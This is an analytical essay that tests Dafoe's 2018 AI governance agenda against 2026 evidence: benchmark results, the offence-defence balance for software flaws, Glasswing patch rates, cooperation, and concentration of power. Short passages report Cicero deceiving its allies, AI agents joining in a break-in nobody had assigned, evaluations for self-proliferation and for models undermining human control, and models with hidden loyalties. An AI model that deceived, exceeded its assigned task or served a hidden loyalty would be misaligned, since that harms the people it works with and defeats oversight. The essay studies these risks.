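ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in an adapted setup that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one.

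Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets ran, including TNW itself. The older model's score came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a gain of 54.9 points between two models released within the same year. In the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard setup with maximum effort. Memory remained a bottleneck for Astra too.

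ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to win the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of moves on each level as its baseline. The model Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

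A government that treated the March score as a forecast would have been badly wrong by September. The unevenness of current systems is good evidence that capabilities arrive at different times, but a gap may last only a few months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

### Whether specialised systems beat general ones

The agenda reports a conjecture by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that specialised defensive AI would dominate general AI because of the advantage specialisation gives it. Dafoe notes that specialised offensive AI should have the same advantage, so general systems could survive only behind massive specialised defences.

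The history of language technology since then mostly counts against the premise. Epoch AI notes that models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised programs across a range of language tasks. The agents that did well on the physics problems were also general products that nobody had built for physics. Robotics fits LeCun's view better, since a trained controller handles movement that a language model cannot. But the general model still decides what to do, and the specialised one carries it out. Believers in a core faculty of intelligence expected a similar arrangement, in which an AGI would use a library of specialised programs.

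But LeCun was talking about conflict, where a cheap, fast system might beat a more intelligent one by reacting sooner, and benchmark scores don't show whether it would.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The most dramatic effect Dafoe considers is AI accelerating its own development. He adds the condition that the "autoregressive parameter" stay above 1, which roughly means that each advance has to lead to a larger one. Suppose the first advance is worth 10 points and each later one is 0.8 times the size of the one before. The advances are then worth 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never passes 50. With a multiplier of 1.1, they are worth 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. AI can therefore help researchers greatly without causing explosive growth.

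Google DeepMind has made conflicting public statements about whether AI is speeding up its AI development. In October 2026, the company had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International.

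Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. The company may also have used "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, since the term can cover anything from a useful coding assistant to a system that designs its successor. The October statement is the better evidence because it is based on measurements, although an index can miss a recent change. The 88% figure measures code changes rather than hours of work, so it can't be used in Amdahl's law to calculate the maximum speed-up. On this evidence, AI is already an important part of AI research, but Google DeepMind's measurements did not show the accelerating growth that Dafoe's condition describes.

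### Common sense and the order of arrival

In 2018 Dafoe thought that many kinds of transformative AI might arrive long before common sense, or before a child's ability to apply lessons to new tasks. His example of a missing ability was solving Winograd schemas. In a well-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it would be the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small".

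In 2018, programs got fewer than two-thirds of the standard set of Winograd schemas right, where guessing would get half. In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a language model trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles got more than 90% of the original ones right. By then, AI could already play Go at a superhuman level and recognize faces with high accuracy. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, AI that solves open problems in mathematics and AI that finds serious software flaws came later.

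By this measure, common sense arrived early, and only surveillance clearly fits Dafoe's suggestion that a transformative capability might come first. But a model can learn to resolve pronouns without being able to learn an unfamiliar task as a child does. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that second ability, and there the order reverses. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture while still failing at ARC-AGI-3 games that ordinary people can work out. Whether general intelligence came early or late therefore depends on which test we use. People who expected one core faculty to lead to all the others would have had trouble saying in advance which test measured it.

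### From a list of possibilities to a set of tests

Dafoe's 2018 list of transformative capabilities was a prompt for research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. It listed nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model under test or in use) and self-proliferation (its ability to copy itself and escape control). The paper's list left out surveillance, finance and manufacturing, which were on Dafoe's, and several of the new entries concern AI acting against its makers.

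Developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to such tests, have narrowed the list further. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and no longer tracked persuasion. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered weapons, cybersecurity and AI research, but it included harmful manipulation and the danger of models undermining human control. These frameworks all set a separate threshold for each capability. Separate thresholds make sense if dangerous capabilities arrive one by one, but a single new model can also cross several at once, and the company would then need all the corresponding safeguards at the same time.

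*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth rather than danger, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a psychological theory that, as Krakauer explains, places general intelligence above broad abilities and narrower skills. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

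An average lets strength in mathematics make up for missing memory, whereas under Dafoe's MIN function, a zero for memory would make the whole score zero. Neither is right for every purpose. The average describes a translator's usefulness fairly well, because a translator can start each document afresh. It is less suitable for judging who could manage a year-long project, which requires remembering what happened months earlier.

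## Attack, defence, cooperation and power

A test score shows what an AI system can do, but not what happens once rival governments or companies have it too. That depends on what the 2018 agenda calls strategic properties. Dafoe explains eight of them roughly like this:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-biased | For a given goal, attacking costs relatively more than defending | A fortified line that only a much larger force can break |
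| Destruction-biased | Destroying value is relatively easy, though capturing it may be hard | Malware that can wreck a power station but can't steal its output |
| First-mover advantage | Actors gain by developing or using the technology before others do | A cyberweapon that disables a rival's missiles, but only before launch |
| Decisive strategic advantage | One actor's lead is large enough for complete world domination | A state that could disarm all the others at once |
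| Dual use | Outsiders can't easily tell dangerous projects from harmless ones | A program that searches code for flaws, for repair or for attack |
| Centralising | Power moves into fewer hands | A model that costs billions to develop and almost nothing to copy |
| Politically valenced | The technology favours authoritarian or democratic government | Cameras that identify everyone at a protest |
| Wisdom-enhancing | The technology helps people decide well | An adviser that warns a government its planned war will probably fail |

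Dafoe expects defence-biased technology to make a world of several great powers more stable, but not everyone agrees. One opposing argument, noted by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, is that easy conquest makes war more of a gamble, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one.

### Why AI as such has no offence-defence balance

Whether AI favours attack differs from one use to another, so it makes little sense to ask the question of AI in general. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask it of particular applications, such as drone swarms, in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. Even "cyber" may be too broad a category. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues against a general advantage for cyberattackers by working out the costs and benefits of one operation, the Stuxnet sabotage of an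 Iranian nuclear facility.

The balance can also change with the amount that both sides spend. Scholars often express it as a ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This implies that the attacker would need $6 million if the defender had spent $2 million, which Garfinkel and Dafoe reject. A wall along half a border is of little use because the attacker can go round it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as useful.

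More spending can favour attack too. Suppose that each missile fired at a ship is met by one interceptor, which works 90% of the time. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten get through. The defenders can't easily solve this by firing many more interceptors per missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

### A model of the search for software flaws

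Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The chance that the defender has missed any given flaw the attacker finds is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

In a simplified version, both sides find the same share p of the flaws, and the formula becomes N·p·(1 − p). If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10%, the attacker has 9 usable ones. At 50% the attacker has 25, and at 90% only 9 again. Better search tools therefore help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

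The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. If defenders fix only a share f of what they find, the attacker's count becomes N·p·(1 − f·p), which changes the outcome considerably:

| Share of 100 flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all finds are fixed | If 80% are fixed | If 30% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
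| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 65.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 70 |

The count peaks at p = 1/(2f). When f is below a half, reaching that peak would require both sides to find more than 100% of the flaws, so every improvement in searching helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is doubtful when AI writes so much new code. It further assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the two sides might find more of the same flaws when both use automated tools than when people search by hand, which would favour the defender. If both sides found exactly the same 50 flaws and the defender fixed them all, the attacker would have none instead of 25.

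A head start can also help defenders. Before either side has the better tool, attackers have 9 usable flaws. If defenders get it first, and find and fix 50 flaws while attackers can still find only 10, attackers have 5. If both sides get it at once, attackers have 25. If defenders fix only 30% of the flaws they find, getting the tool first lowers the attackers' count much less, from 9.7 to 8.5.

### What happened in 2026

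Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release and offered it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes the scheme as a differential access programme.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results mostly favour attackers, although defenders can use the same skill to check that a suspected flaw is real.

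The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Among 21 large software organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the models, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than better models. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Both favour defenders, whose staff have to review every report.

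Fixing flaws has been much slower. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12%. In May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or about 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November the proportion fixed had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

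VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, included only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 covers every fix that maintainers released. Neither count includes what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. Companies can fix flaws faster in their own systems, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes one such effort.

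Many of the reports are recent and some are false alarms, so the 12% isn't the model's f. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review. Still, the open-source fixing rate would have to rise a lot to exceed one half. Duplicates in the ledger also jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck had warned that others would find the same flaws if they went unfixed for long. If attackers use similar tools, they will often find these flaws too.

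So far, known attacks have not grown nearly as fast as known flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had begun using 495 catalogued flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of new flaws catalogued in that time, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

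These figures count against predictions of an immediate flood of attacks, but they are only weak evidence that defence is winning. Cataloguing more flaws lowers the percentage even if just as many are exploited. The reports also can't include secret attacks, the kind Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) also reports that one measure worsened, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use falling from 120 days to 80.

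The best news for defenders came in October, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has found, so in the model it lowers N. An attacker gains little from knowing the proof. Most software still has no such protection. Even for these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specific ways in, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system.

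### Cooperation

In the agenda, Dafoe also asks whether AI could help rivals avoid conflict. He suggests that AI might mediate disputes, find deals that strangers could make, or check whether countries are keeping an agreement while protecting their secrets. It might also help with commitment problems, where both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Courts can hold companies to a contract but aren't strong enough to bind great powers, so Dafoe asks whether great powers could write heavy penalties into contracts that an AI system would judge.

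Dafoe and colleagues turned these questions into a technical programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They divide the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding other actors, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and reputations. They also warn that cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when companies fix prices. AI agents cooperated in a harmful way in July 2026, when they joined in a break-in that nobody had assigned.

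Mediation has the best evidence so far. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements that small groups in Britain could endorse on divisive political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, and it may not carry over to negotiations between armed states, because the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing.

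The evidence on commitment comes mostly from games. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero negotiated in plain language in the board game Diplomacy, and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but other researchers later found that it had deceived its allies. Also in 2022, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind let simpler Diplomacy programs make formal agreements. Programs that broke agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but lost most of it when the others punished them for it.

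Punishment works in the game Diplomacy partly because everyone can see each move. Countries can hide a weapons programme or an AI training run, so AI would have to make monitoring much better before it could enforce a treaty. Commitment devices can also make things worse, because a government that could bind itself to keep a promise could also bind itself to carry out a threat.

### Who gains power

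In slides for a machine learning conference, Dafoe suggested that AI industries might be natural global monopolies. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and almost nothing to run, a company with a billion customers can recover the cost at $10 each, while one with ten million has to charge $1,000. The larger company can then undercut its rival and spend the profits on the next model.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance, believed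 by June that nobody could still keep AI's powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands.

The two tendencies can continue together because they affect different capabilities. Some abilities, such as breaking into an old hospital system, are dangerous once they pass a fixed threshold, and these spread as prices fall. Others, such as designing better weapons or trading faster, matter only relative to a rival's, so the owner of the best model keeps an advantage even if last year's model is free.

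Concentrated power is also a danger inside countries. Dafoe warns in his agenda that surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could move power from the public to leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a more specific mechanism. Someone who seizes power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that replaced them would remove this obstacle. The report identifies three things that could make a coup easier: AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that developers build in and that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities for a small group.

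This argument is about future systems, and nobody has carried out such a coup. It also depends on AI that can replace most of the people a ruler needs, including those who do physical work, where language models are still weak. But the report's remedies are useful well before AI reaches that point. They include auditing models for hidden loyalties, setting rules against helping with a coup, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

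Sharing access conflicts with Project Glasswing's approach. Restricting a dangerous model keeps it from criminals, but also gives a few organisations exclusive access. In October, Anthropic widened access somewhat by merging Glasswing and another programme into three tiers (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Probably no level of access is safest against both criminals and coups.

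### Whether wisdom comes first

Dafoe asks how likely it is that some properties will arrive before others, for example "wisdom AI" before "decisive cyber first strike AI". "Wisdom AI" is his term for AI that gives good advice. Decisive cyber first strike AI would let one side disable its rivals before they could respond. If wisdom AI came first, governments would have better advice while deciding what to do about the weapon.

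Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can influence the order in which AI applications arrive. They want to speed up those that help people understand the world, coordinate, or counter specific dangers. Funders could pay for training data and for the software around a model, and institutions could prepare to adopt the tools early. If AI progress is fast, having a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter a great deal.

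The main objection is that protective and dangerous applications often depend on the same general abilities. A better strategic adviser could help to plan an attack, and a better bug-finder helps both attackers and defenders. If one general model makes both kinds of application possible as soon as it appears, there may be no way to change which comes first.

This is a good objection to speeding up general abilities, but a weaker one to speeding up the steps that only defenders need. In software security, those steps are repairing flaws, installing the repairs and proving that code is safe. The 2026 figures suggest that these steps, rather than finding flaws, are holding defenders back. Funding them would do more good than funding another tool for finding flaws, and would help attackers much less.

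Forecasting results give some evidence about AI's ability to advise, since advice depends partly on predicting what will happen. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

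AI therefore reached roughly the level of good human forecasters in the same year that Mythos Preview made its jump in exploiting software. Nothing in the public evidence on Mythos comes close to a decisive first strike, so on a narrow reading AI is closer to giving good strategic advice than to enabling such a strike. But forecasting contests supply clear questions that are answered within months. They don't test whether an AI could also work out which questions to ask and say which outcomes are worth pursuing, as an adviser to a government in a crisis would have to, or whether the government would listen.
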